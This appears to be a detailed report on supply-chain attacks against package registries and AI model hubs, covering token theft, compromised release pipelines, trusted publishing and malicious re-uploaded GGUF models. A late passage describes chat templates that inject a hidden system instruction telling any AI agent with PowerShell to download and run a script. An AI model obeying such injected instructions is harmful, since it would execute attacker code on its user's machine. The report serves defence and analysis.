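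Those 214 cases aren't necessarily attacks. The original publisher may have continued to release software after losing interest in the domain, and the researchers didn't compare the code or the signatures. Maven Central's operator announced in 2024 that it had disabled accounts with expired domains, but some of the affected namespaces still received new releases in 2026.

A verified badge on Hugging Face could have the same weakness if the hub checks the domain only when it grants the badge. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues recommend checking a domain every time someone relies on it, or making the approval expire. Most of the lapsed domains behind Maven namespaces expired just after a yearly renewal date, so an annual check would catch many of them.

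## How are genuine publishers' accounts and release pipelines taken over?

Attackers can get into a genuine publisher's account by buying an expired email domain. They also steal access tokens and break into the systems that build and upload the publisher's releases.

If an attacker uploads a harmful version of AIOrg/Translator_v1 from AIOrg's own account, only the files are wrong, so the upload passes every check on the name. Even a permanent account number would match.

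The best-documented cases come from package registries, and several involve libraries that people use to train or run AI models.

### What a release pipeline holds

Many publishers now automate their releases. When a developer approves a new version, a build service such as GitHub Actions or CircleCI starts a temporary machine that fetches the source code, tests it, builds the package and uploads it to the registry. The publisher lists these steps in a file called a workflow. To save time, the service keeps some files in a cache and reuses them in later builds.

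The build machine traditionally authenticates to the registry as the publisher, using an access token that the publisher has stored in the build service. Anyone with a copy of the token can upload from anywhere until somebody revokes it. Two-factor login doesn't prevent this, because the second factor is required when a person logs in but not when a program uses a token.

The pipeline also runs a lot of code that the publisher didn't write, including testing tools, security scanners and other libraries. Any of it may be able to read the stored tokens.

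### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics makes a Python library for detecting objects in images. The library had almost 60 million downloads when an attacker published a malicious version, 8.3.41, on 4 December 2024, according to a summary republished by Beyond Identity. The attacker got in through a previously reported script injection flaw. In a script injection attack, an outsider hides a command in text that a workflow handles, such as the title of a proposed change, and the build machine runs it.

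The attacker then tampered with the cache that Ultralytics used when building its package, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). The genuine workflow combined the project's source code with the poisoned cache and uploaded the result as an official release. A user who read the source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong with it.

The attacker published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 in this way, then used an old PyPI token to upload 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly. Ultralytics had adopted trusted publishing, a newer method that needs no stored token, but the workflow could still read the old one, and nobody had revoked it. PyPI thought the token might be left over from before the change.

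PyPI could tell the two waves apart because trusted publishing can produce an attestation, a signed record of the pipeline that published a file. The first wave had valid attestations, so investigators knew to look for the problem in the source code or the build. The second wave had no attestations and matched nothing in the source repository. But installation tools didn't check for attestations, so users weren't warned about either wave.

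Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the malicious versions installed the cryptocurrency miner XMRig and were available for more than 12 hours. A miner slows a computer down, which gives the owner a chance to notice it. Later attackers tried to steal passwords and keys.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that connects programs to AI models from many companies. A server running it often holds the keys to all of an organization's model accounts. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP stole the project's release tokens through a security tool the project used.

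LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explained the theft in *Security Townhall Updates*. Their pipeline used Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for security flaws. They hadn't pinned Trivy to a particular version, so the pipeline picked up a version the attackers had compromised. Every step ran in the same environment, which stored the tokens for PyPI and other services as environment variables, so the malicious scanner could read them.

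Pinning Trivy, the scanner, to an earlier version would have kept the malicious version out. Even a malicious version could not have accessed the tokens if the scanner had run in a separate environment.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and soon after they uploaded 1.82.8. They didn't change the project's source code on GitHub. Version 1.82.7 contained malware in LiteLLM's server program. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware could run on a machine even if nobody opened LiteLLM.

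According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for environment variables, database passwords, cloud credentials and server login keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an official-looking address that didn't belong to the company.

FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that someone used the owner's GitHub account to close a public warning as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the author's accounts too. A user who checked with the project that morning could have wrongly concluded that the release was safe.

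### How many people did it reach?

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, and that the malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times.

The download count supports PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,500 to 2,000 times a minute. They downloaded the malicious versions 119,000 times, which averages about 780 a minute over that time. Over 40 minutes, it would average nearly 3,000 a minute, more than the normal rate for all versions combined. PyPI inferred that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took whatever version was newest.

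Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running it as a server, were not affected because the image pinned its versions. Some people who hadn't chosen LiteLLM still received the malware because another library they installed depended on it.

The number of victims is less certain. Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, the security company Hudson Rock later found an archive of 433,909 files, including 118,829 sets of data from build machines, which it connected to 2,488 business domains.

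The same article says that 434,000 pipelines may have been exposed, but that figure looks like a count of files, not pipelines. The security company CloudSEK, which also examined stolen data, linked about 434,000 files to more than 2,500 organizations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) points out that these totals are not a count of victims. An organization's name in a stolen file doesn't prove that the thieves got a working password.

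Stolen tokens led to further attacks. Akamai (2026) reports that the group tampered with KICS, another security scanner, on 23 March, then LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services, on 27 March. Each compromised project can give the attackers tokens for others, because people who install software libraries often publish libraries of their own.

### How trusted publishing works

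LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted trusted publishing after the attacks. Larson of the Python Software Foundation describes it as a policy that the publisher sets up in advance and the registry checks at each upload:

1. The publisher tells the registry which pipeline may upload the package, for example by giving a GitHub repository and workflow.
2. When the pipeline runs, the build service issues it a signed identity token that names the repository and workflow.
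3. The registry checks the signature and compares these details with the publisher's policy.
4. If they match, the registry lets the pipeline upload with a token that soon expires.

The publisher no longer has to store a long-lived token, so a malicious scanner has less to steal and must quickly use whatever it steals.

LiteLLM couldn't have used this method in March because its build system was CircleCI, and PyPI accepted identity tokens only from GitHub and three other services. Support for CircleCI was still in preview in August, according to CircleCI's *Publish to PyPI using OIDC trusted publishing*. LiteLLM moved its releases to GitHub Actions instead.

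Trusted publishing identifies the pipeline, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls what the pipeline does. Posit's *Trusted publishing* warns users of its publishing service that anyone who can run the authorized pipeline can publish.

### The worm with valid proof

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious files under the names of 42 packages from TanStack, a widely used set of JavaScript tools. TanStack used trusted publishing, and the files had valid attestations. SLSA (2026), the project behind a standard for recording how software was built, explains how the attacker obtained the attestations.

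The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. One workflow automatically ran code from such proposals with the main project's permissions, before anyone had accepted them. The attacker's code planted files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow next ran, the planted code took the identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

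The attestations correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the build service, so a user who checked all three against the expected values would have accepted the malware.

npm's attestations reach Build Level 2 of the SLSA standard, at which a hosted service builds the package and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't plant files in another's cache or read the signing keys. SLSA argues that a Level 3 service would have prevented this attack. But even a Level 3 attestation doesn't establish that the source code is harmless or that the publisher wrote a safe workflow.

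The stolen token was used to publish the malware during two runs, both of which then failed because TanStack's own tests had found a problem. An automatic alert for packages published during failed runs could have warned TanStack within minutes. Instead, TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers (InfoQ, 2026).

The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that TeamPCP published more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages within five hours. The related Shai-Hulud worm also reached PyTorch Lightning, a library for training AI models. SafeDep's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised* found the worm in versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, where it started as soon as a program loaded the library.

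### Mistral's packages

The worm also attacked the French AI company Mistral. It published malicious versions of the company's npm and PyPI libraries, which developers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. Mistral (2026) traced the attack to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure.

The npm versions couldn't run the malware because they referred to a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version, 2.4.6, stole credentials from Linux machines when a program loaded the library. It was available for about three hours.

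Mistral normally released its mistralai package through trusted publishing, but GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) found no commit or workflow run for version 2.4.6 in the source repository. The worm had bypassed the pipeline, probably with an ordinary token, which PyPI accepts even for projects that use trusted publishing. Ultralytics had the same weakness in 2024.

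### LiteLLM again

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its pipeline, pinned its build tools and began signing releases. Even so, on 21 October 2026 attackers published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stayed on PyPI for about two hours.

This time the attackers used LiteLLM's own pipeline. They stole GitHub tokens with a leaked master key that nobody had revoked, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). They pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository, and it built, signed and published their malware, according to Neely's *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (2026), which is based on the maintainers' report.

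PyPI had advised projects to require a person's approval before each release. But *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used the stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. An approval step adds little protection if the same stolen credentials can complete it.

The malware again ran every time Python started. It included a backdoor and a credential stealer, according to Singh (2026) in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. Microsoft researchers Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the malware could load more code from a remote server.

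A month later, in November, attackers also hijacked the official PyPI package of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a library for building AI agents, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. They released two malicious versions within 33 minutes and tried to steal secrets from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from GitHub Actions, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. GitHub Actions secrets can include tokens for publishing other software.

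### Would checking the proof have helped?

An installation tool could refuse any release that lacks an attestation from the project's usual pipeline. The table shows how this rule would have worked in five of these cases.

| Malicious release | How the attacker published it | Would the rule have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Genuine pipeline with a poisoned cache | No |
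| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Leftover PyPI token | Yes |
| TanStack packages | Identity token stolen from a genuine run | No |
| Mistral's PyPI library 2.4.6 | Upload outside the pipeline | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Official pipeline pointed at a lookalike repository | Only if the attestation named the lookalike and the tool checked |

The rule is still worth having because it would make a stolen upload token useless on its own. It wouldn't have helped LiteLLM in March, when the project had no trusted pipeline to compare with.

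PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore very recent releases. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks and the one on Mistral's library, since all the malicious versions disappeared within hours. Users need an exception for urgent security fixes. A cooldown also works only if someone else finds the malware during the wait, which is fairly likely for a popular package because security companies constantly scan new releases.

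### Exposed tokens on Hugging Face

Publishers on model hubs use access tokens too, and some have accidentally made them public. In 2023 the company Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face tokens that developers had left in their code by mistake. It found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google.

Of these tokens, 655 let their holder change files, including 77 that gave this access to files belonging to organizations. Lasso could have replaced models in Meta's Llama 2 family and models from BigScience and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. An attacker could have copied the tokens from public pages without breaking into anything. Lasso reported them to their owners and to Hugging Face.

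Hugging Face tightened its rules in 2024, after a separate incident in which someone may have accessed secrets stored for Spaces. It removed tokens that belonged to whole organizations, improved its detection of leaked tokens so that it could cancel them, and urged users to switch to fine-grained tokens, which publishers can limit to particular repositories and actions. Lasso's figures are from 2023, before these changes, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count since.

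### The conversion bot

In February 2024 HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack on a Hugging Face service that converted model weights from pickle files to the safer safetensors format. After each conversion, a bot called SFconvertbot proposed the new file to the model's owner.

The service had to open a pickle file to convert it. HiddenLayer created a file that ran code when opened and showed how an attacker could steal the token of Hugging Face's own bot. The attacker could then have proposed changes to any public repository in the bot's name, or tampered with models that other people submitted for conversion. If somebody submitted a private model, the attacker could also have stolen that user's token.

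The bot's proposed change took effect only if the model's owner accepted it. But many owners had good reason to trust the bot, and few people can inspect a file of several billion numbers. HiddenLayer didn't report any criminal use of the method.

PyTorch 2.6 began blocking such code by default, which closed the route that the demonstration used. A conversion service that runs an older version or has the block switched off would still be at risk. It would be safer to open strangers' files on a machine that holds no valuable tokens and submit the results from a separate machine.

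### Has anyone replaced a major publisher's weights?

There is no publicly known case of an attacker using a stolen account or token to replace an established publisher's weights on a model hub. Lasso and HiddenLayer showed that it was possible, but they were researchers. Mistral publishes models on Hugging Face, but its report on the May attack lists only npm and PyPI packages. (The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face itself was an attack on the platform, not on one publisher's account.)

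The hijacked libraries give attackers a plausible route to hub accounts. Hugging Face tells publishers who automatically copy a project from GitHub to store their hub token as a GitHub secret named HF_TOKEN. Workflows commonly pass such secrets to programs as environment variables, which the LiteLLM malware collected. Nobody has reported that the attackers used a token stolen in that attack to change a model.

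A careful attacker could also be hard to detect. Malware in a package usually contacts a server or starts an unexpected program, and scanners look for both, but weights retrained to give bad answers do neither. New commits to a model are also normal, since publishers regularly correct configuration files and documentation. The absence of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against hidden malware than against altered weights.

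### What Hugging Face offers now

Hugging Face offers two-factor login, but that doesn't protect an access token stored on a developer's laptop or in a release pipeline. PyPI requires two-factor login, and attackers still hijacked LiteLLM twice.

Fine-grained tokens limit the damage from a theft. Hugging Face's *GitHub Actions* recommends giving a pipeline a token for only the repository that it updates. If AIOrg does this, a thief who steals the token for a minor test model can't use it to change Translator_v1. But a thief who steals the token for Translator_v1 could still replace that model, which most of AIOrg's users download.

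Publishers have also been able to use trusted publishing since 8 June 2026. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) compares it to the systems on npm and PyPI. It works with GitHub, GitLab, CircleCI and any other build service that supports the same identity standard. Each upload token lasts one hour and can change only one repository, according to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, whereas an ordinary token lasts until somebody revokes it.

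An hour is still long enough to upload a configuration file or some Python code, and probably a small model. After adopting trusted publishing, AIOrg would also have to revoke its old tokens, or it could suffer a second wave of attacks, as Ultralytics did.

Anyone with write permission for a Hugging Face repository can add a trusted publisher to it. An attacker who briefly controls an employee's account could therefore authorize their own pipeline and might keep access after the employee changes the password. A publisher recovering from a break-in should check the list of trusted pipelines as well as the tokens. Hugging Face records additions to that list in its audit logs.

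The policy can also be vulnerable to name reuse. In Hugging Face's example, the publisher identifies the trusted pipeline by the name of its GitHub repository. AIOrg might abandon its GitHub account but keep publishing on Hugging Face by other means. A stranger who takes over the old GitHub name might then be able to run a pipeline that matches AIOrg's policy.

GitHub has begun to address this. According to Posit, repositories created since 15 July 2026 include permanent ID numbers in one part of their identity tokens by default, and owners of older repositories can switch this on. The numbers help only if the hub checks them. Hugging Face compares details exactly, according to its documentation, but the example given there uses only the names of the repository, branch and workflow.

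### Checking the files separately

Hugging Face attributes uploads made through trusted publishing to a special system user and records which build service they came from. Someone reviewing AIOrg's commits could therefore notice one that didn't come through the usual pipeline. The ordinary download function doesn't check where commits came from, and such a check wouldn't reveal a compromised pipeline.

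For software packages, SLSA suggests that independent groups rebuild the same source code on their own machines and compare the results. This could have exposed the poisoned caches at Ultralytics and TanStack. Rebuilding is much less practical for a large model, because training costs too much to repeat and a second run may not produce exactly the same weights.

AIOrg could instead compute a checksum of the weights as soon as training ends, before the release pipeline handles them, and sign it with a key that the pipeline never holds. An attacker who controlled only the pipeline could replace the weights but couldn't produce a matching signature. Users would have to get AIOrg's public key from somewhere other than the model's repository, or the attacker could replace the key too.

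## Who distributes a model: its developer or the people who repackage it?

Even if AIOrg signs its weights, the signature won't match a copy someone else converted, because conversion changes the files. Many people who run models on their own computers use converted copies, since the originals need more memory than their machines have.

### How quantization shrinks a model

Developers usually publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, at 16 bits each, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB. Quantization stores the weights less precisely. At 4 bits each, they take up about 4 GB, which many laptops and ordinary graphics cards can hold.

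Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the converter divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If a block's scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as the whole number 2, and the program that runs the model multiplies 2 by 0.1 to get 0.2. In one simple scheme, every 32 weights share a 16-bit scale. This adds half a bit per weight, so the 8 billion parameters take up 4.5 GB.

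Nobody can recover the lost precision from the quantized copy. Any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 in that block becomes 0.2, so many slightly different originals would produce the same file.

### What a GGUF file contains

Programs that run models locally, such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama, read GGUF, a format that stores the weights, the data for splitting text into pieces and the chat template in one file, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 explains in *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026). A repository often offers the same model at several levels of precision, and users choose the largest file that fits in memory.

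The template can be a substantial program. The one that comes with Google's Gemma 4 has about 250 lines and runs whenever someone adds a message, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*. Whoever makes the GGUF file chooses this program as well as the weights.

### Who makes the copies?

TheBloke was the best-known re-uploader in 2023 but stopped publishing new conversions in early 2024. Since then, bartowski has converted many of the major releases, while mradermacher also converts large numbers of obscure models that small developers have adapted. TheBloke's old repositories are still online and can be changed. Palo Alto Networks lists a December 2025 correction to the chat template in one of them, so the security of that account still matters.

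Other developers also build on re-uploaders' copies. The account Unsloth, for example, publishes quantized models and versions prepared for further training. In a summer 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face ranked it as the third-largest source of derivative models, behind Qwen, with 151,448 derivatives, and Google, with 82,506. Qwen had more than 170,000 by the autumn, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). A mistake in one of Unsloth's copies could therefore spread to models by people who have never dealt with the original developer.

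Large companies repackage models too. In the first seven months of 2026, the chipmaker AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original model of that size, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

Some developers publish their own quantized versions. Tencent released official GGUF files for its Hy3 model within eleven days of the original, according to *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026). Alibaba and Google have done the same for some Qwen and Gemma models. Users who can find an official file don't have to trust a re-uploader as well as the developer.

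### Ollama's copies

In Ollama's library, models that Ollama publishes have names without an owner, such as qwen3:8b, where the part after the colon selects a version. The names of other users' models start with the username. Someone who requests qwen3:8b gets a file that Ollama prepared, although the name identifies only Alibaba's model.

Ollama packages a model using the instructions in a Modelfile. The Modelfile names a GGUF file and can set a chat template, a standing instruction and other options, according to the forum thread *What Is the Right Way to Configure GGUF Models?*. The resulting package has a manifest that lists its parts with a hash for each, so users can identify a file in the library without downloading it.

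Ollama can also fetch GGUF files from Hugging Face, but the chat template it uses may differ from the one in the file. In another thread, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user reported such a mismatch in a copy by bartowski. The reply suggested that, if the user had read the file correctly, Hugging Face's connection to Ollama had probably simplified the template. Someone who inspects the GGUF file could therefore approve a template that Ollama doesn't use.

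### How many downloads go through re-uploaders?

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal download records to measure the role of these accounts. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. Four of the nine researchers worked for Hugging Face.

Automatic downloads are especially common for old models. To reduce their effect, the researchers also looked separately at models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The table shows some of the accounts with the largest shares of these newer models' downloads.

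| Account | What it publishes | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---:|
| lmstudio-community | Conversions for local programs | 16.4% |
| deepseek-ai | DeepSeek's own models | 9.6% |
| comfy | Repackaged models for ComfyUI, an image program | 5.4% |
| Qwen | Alibaba's own models | 4.6% |
| mlx-community | Conversions for Apple computers | 2.6% |

lmstudio-community had a larger share than any developer, and the three repackagers in the table together had 24.4%. An attacker who took over lmstudio-community could therefore reach more users of recent models than one who took over DeepSeek's account.

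These figures exclude older models. Over the hub's whole recorded history, using a similar filter for age, lmstudio-community's share was only 4.0%. In a separate sample of the most popular models, quantized models accounted for 3.8% of downloads in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. A single account in the table can have a larger share than all quantized models in that sample because the two cover different sets of models.

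Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, according to 华尔街见闻. Models this small need little memory even at full precision, so re-uploaders matter much more for large language models that people run at home than for the hub as a whole.

The data end in August 2025 and omit downloads from Ollama's own library. They also don't show how many people used a repackaged model because they preferred it and how many just clicked the first result.

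### What can a user check?

A hash is enough to check an exact copy. Kj0rdan's *GGUF / GGML model mirror*, for example, offers unmodified copies of four converted models and names the source file for each, so a user can compare the hashes. A match proves that Kj0rdan copied the file correctly, but not that the person who converted the model did so honestly.

A hash can't connect a conversion to the developer's original, because even an honest conversion produces a file with a different hash. The model card usually has a "base model" field that names the original, but the uploader fills it in. A dishonest uploader can name Qwen there and publish a retrained model, or one from another family.

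Quantized models can be hard to identify. *Learning From the Best* found no single marker for them on Hugging Face, so it searched names and tags, which uploaders choose, for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit", while excluding "unquantized".

### Repeating the conversion

The best check is to convert the original again and compare the results. To get the same file, the checker needs to know:

- the exact commit of the original model
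- the version of the conversion program
- the precision and other settings
- any calibration data, which some converters use to decide which weights need the most accuracy

In commit messages that Palo Alto Networks lists, TheBloke recorded the exact version of llama.cpp used to make each file. Someone repeating the work would still need to know which commit of the original model TheBloke had used.

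If every weight matches, the uploader almost certainly did nothing to the weights but convert them. The files' hashes may still differ because the title or template differs, so it is better to compare the weights separately from the other contents. A mismatch in the weights is harder to interpret, since a different version of the conversion program could cause one without any tampering.

A checker who can't reproduce the file exactly can compare each quantized weight with the original. In the example above, 0.2 is close enough to 0.234, because simple rounding never moves a weight by more than half the scale, or 0.05. Retraining would probably move many weights further than that. But an attacker could try to change the model's behaviour by moving many weights within the permitted range, so this test is weaker than an exact match.

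Users can also ask the original model and the repackaged copy the same questions. Some answers will differ because the copy has lower numerical precision, and a test is unlikely to include a rare phrase that an attacker has chosen as a trigger.

None of these methods is practical for most users. Someone who can download the original and convert it doesn't need the re-uploader's file. It would make more sense for a hub or an independent group to repeat each popular conversion once and publish the results.

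The method is also limited when the copy is meant to differ from the original. "Uncensored" or "abliterated" models have been altered to remove their refusals, so they won't match the developer's weights. At best, a checker could trace the GGUF file to the altered model's full-precision version, if whoever altered it published one.

### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

In November 2026 Düzgün searched the whole hub for malicious GGUF files on behalf of the security project Malspark. The company Splunk had also examined GGUF chat templates in *Trust at Inference Time* because it was concerned that few users can see the instructions their models receive.

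According to Faisal, 226,310 of the 3,273,389 public repositories on the hub on 26 November (about 7%) contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. That averages about 11 GB per GGUF repository. The scan also read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup.

Düzgün found five malicious models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. They had 2,428 downloads by 27 November:

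| Repository | Downloads | Where the attack was |
|---|---:|---|
| Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | 1,488 | A hidden program and the chat template |
| Mir2k/Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | 458 | A hidden program and the chat template |
| Three "cyber" models from timdedid | 482 | The chat template |

Hugging Face disabled all five. By 28 November the total had reached 2,807.

### A program planted first and armed later

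On 22 November, a new account called Mir2k created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The attacker may have wanted to be ready when those models came out.

The other two repositories received working models on 22 and 24 November. Each file also contained a Windows program after the weights. The start of a GGUF file lists the position of every block of weights, and programs that run models locally read only those blocks. The models therefore ran normally, and the hidden program did nothing. The safetensors loader, by contrast, rejects files with extra data at the end.

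The chat templates were harmless at first. On 26 November the attacker replaced both, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates made the model begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it.

The program, which its author called ollie, gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It stole browser passwords, targeted two cryptocurrency wallets, recorded keystrokes and the screen, and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the program could not read passwords protected by Chrome's newer encryption.

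People who downloaded the models before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template that triggered it. A user who pinned one of those earlier commits would have been safe from the update, but the program would have stayed on their disk. Even if they had read the template carefully before pinning, they would have found nothing wrong with it.

The first model's name suggested that it had passed through three parties. Alibaba made Qwen3.5, Huihui is known for removing refusals from other developers' models, and Mir2k appeared only to have converted the result. Users who trusted Alibaba and Huihui had no evidence that either was connected to the file.

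### Instructions for AI agents

The three models from timdedid were identical copies of Qwen3 1.7B, a small Alibaba model, though one had "qwen3.8" in its name. They were aimed at people who work in computer security. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction, hidden from the user, for any AI agent with access to PowerShell to download and run a script.

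The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so nobody but the attackers knows what it would have done. Comparing the weights with Alibaba's might not have revealed the instruction, because it was in the template.

timdedid had also published a model on Ollama as timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled the originals, the Ollama copy was still available and had 173 downloads. KIberblick requested only its manifest and found that the hash of the model file exactly matched the malicious one. Hubs could use the same check to find copies of files that another hub has removed. It wouldn't find a copy in which the attacker had changed even one character.

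### Why five may be too low

The scan found one malicious repository for about every 45,000 with GGUF files. This is good evidence that hidden programs and openly malicious templates were rare on Hugging Face that day, but much weaker evidence about re-uploaders' copies in general.

Düzgün looked for suspicious templates and extra data in the files, so the scan would have missed a model retrained to give bad answers. The count also leaves out malware in other formats, such as pickle files.

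The scan covered only repositories that were public on one day, so it missed private ones and any that the hub had already removed, including the AI agent's fake models from two days earlier. If Düzgün had checked only the templates on 25 November, both of Mir2k's models would have passed.

The risk was also uneven, as all five models were labelled uncensored or abliterated. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July. Five in 6,500 is one in 1,300, about 35 times the rate for GGUF repositories as a whole. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different months and some of the 6,500 may not be in GGUF. Still, the category suits attackers for the same reason anthfu's unofficial models did.

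Hugging Face's own checks would have struggled with the larger files. Its virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick, and a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits. But a scanner can find extra data without reading the whole file, by calculating from the start of the file where the weights should end and comparing that with the file's size. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, checks models on the hub without downloading them in full. It can also remove the extra data and replace the template without changing the weights.

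### Why people still need re-uploaders

Many people would have no usable model if they downloaded only from developers. Re-uploaders often have a converted version ready before the developer does. Speed matters because, as Hugging Face found, interest in a new model usually peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. People who waited eleven days for Tencent's official files would have missed about a quarter of that time.

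Copies can also remain available after the original is removed. The company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, and volunteers published a copy under a new account. In Longpre and colleagues' count, that copy accounted for 2.4% of downloads of recent models. Without it, programs that depended on the model would have had no obvious replacement.

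Re-uploaders also help correct official releases. In *Chat template*, Handgun1773 told bartowski that the template in a GGUF file didn't match the instructions on the original model card. The mistake came from the developer's repository, where Handgun1773 had already proposed a correction. Bartowski offered to remake the file once the developer accepted it.

Repairs to repackaged models depend on volunteers' time and equipment. In *Update chat template*, CISCai asked a re-uploader to install a newer template and supplied a script that could do so without converting the weights again. In *Update chat templates*, CISCai made the same request to a volunteer who no longer had the server rented for the conversion. The volunteer would have had to download all the files, change them and upload them again. Some copies therefore keep a fault long after the developer has fixed it.

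A repair of this kind looks much like Mir2k's change on 26 November, which replaced the template and left the weights alone. Pinning a commit protects users from such an attack, but it also makes them miss repairs. Local programs could keep the old template after an update and show the user the changes before switching to the new one. Most people can't judge a change to billions of weights, but they might well notice a new instruction to begin every answer with a command.

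## What rules could decide who may hold a name?

Every model hub and package registry needs rules for who may take a name, what proof they must give, who can have the name after they leave, and who settles disputes. On most major registries, an attacker can claim any unregistered name, but Maven Central asks for proof first. *Detecting Active and Stealthy Typosquatting Threats in Package Registries* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *ConfuGuard*, overstates this by saying that an attacker can do so on all the major registries.

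| | Who may take a name | Proof of identity | After the owner leaves | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Anyone with a matching web domain or code-hosting account | Control of the domain or account | Old releases stay online | Its operator, Sonatype |
| npm | Anyone; each account gets a scope in its own name | None | Established packages usually stay online | npm's staff |
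| PyPI | Anyone | None beyond a working email address | A deleted project's name is free immediately | PyPI's maintainers, then a working group |
| Docker Hub | Anyone, except for names without an owner | None for ordinary accounts | Unclear | Docker's staff |
| Hugging Face | Anyone | None, except for the optional badge | Strangers can register at least some released names | Hugging Face's staff |
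| ModelScope | Anyone with an account | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ollama | Anyone, except for names without an owner | None for ordinary accounts | Unclear | Unclear |

Checking proof and settling disputes takes staff, and not every registry can pay for them. For-profit companies operate npm and Maven Central, while non-profits operate PyPI and RubyGems, according to OpenSSF's *How to Make Programming Language Package Repositories More Secure* (2024). (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.)

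### Names tied to a web domain

A namespace on Maven Central is a web domain written in reverse. If AIOrg owns aiorg.com, it can claim com.aiorg by adding a code from the registry to the domain's DNS records. A stranger who doesn't control the domain can't claim com.aiorg, even if AIOrg hasn't claimed it yet.

This rule also lets two honest companies with the same name coexist. Suppose a Canadian translation company and a Spanish dental company are both called AIOrg. On Maven Central they could be ca.aiorg and es.aiorg, but on Hugging Face only the first to register could use the name AIOrg. Maven Central can leave most naming disputes to the domain system, which has an arbitration procedure for trademark owners.

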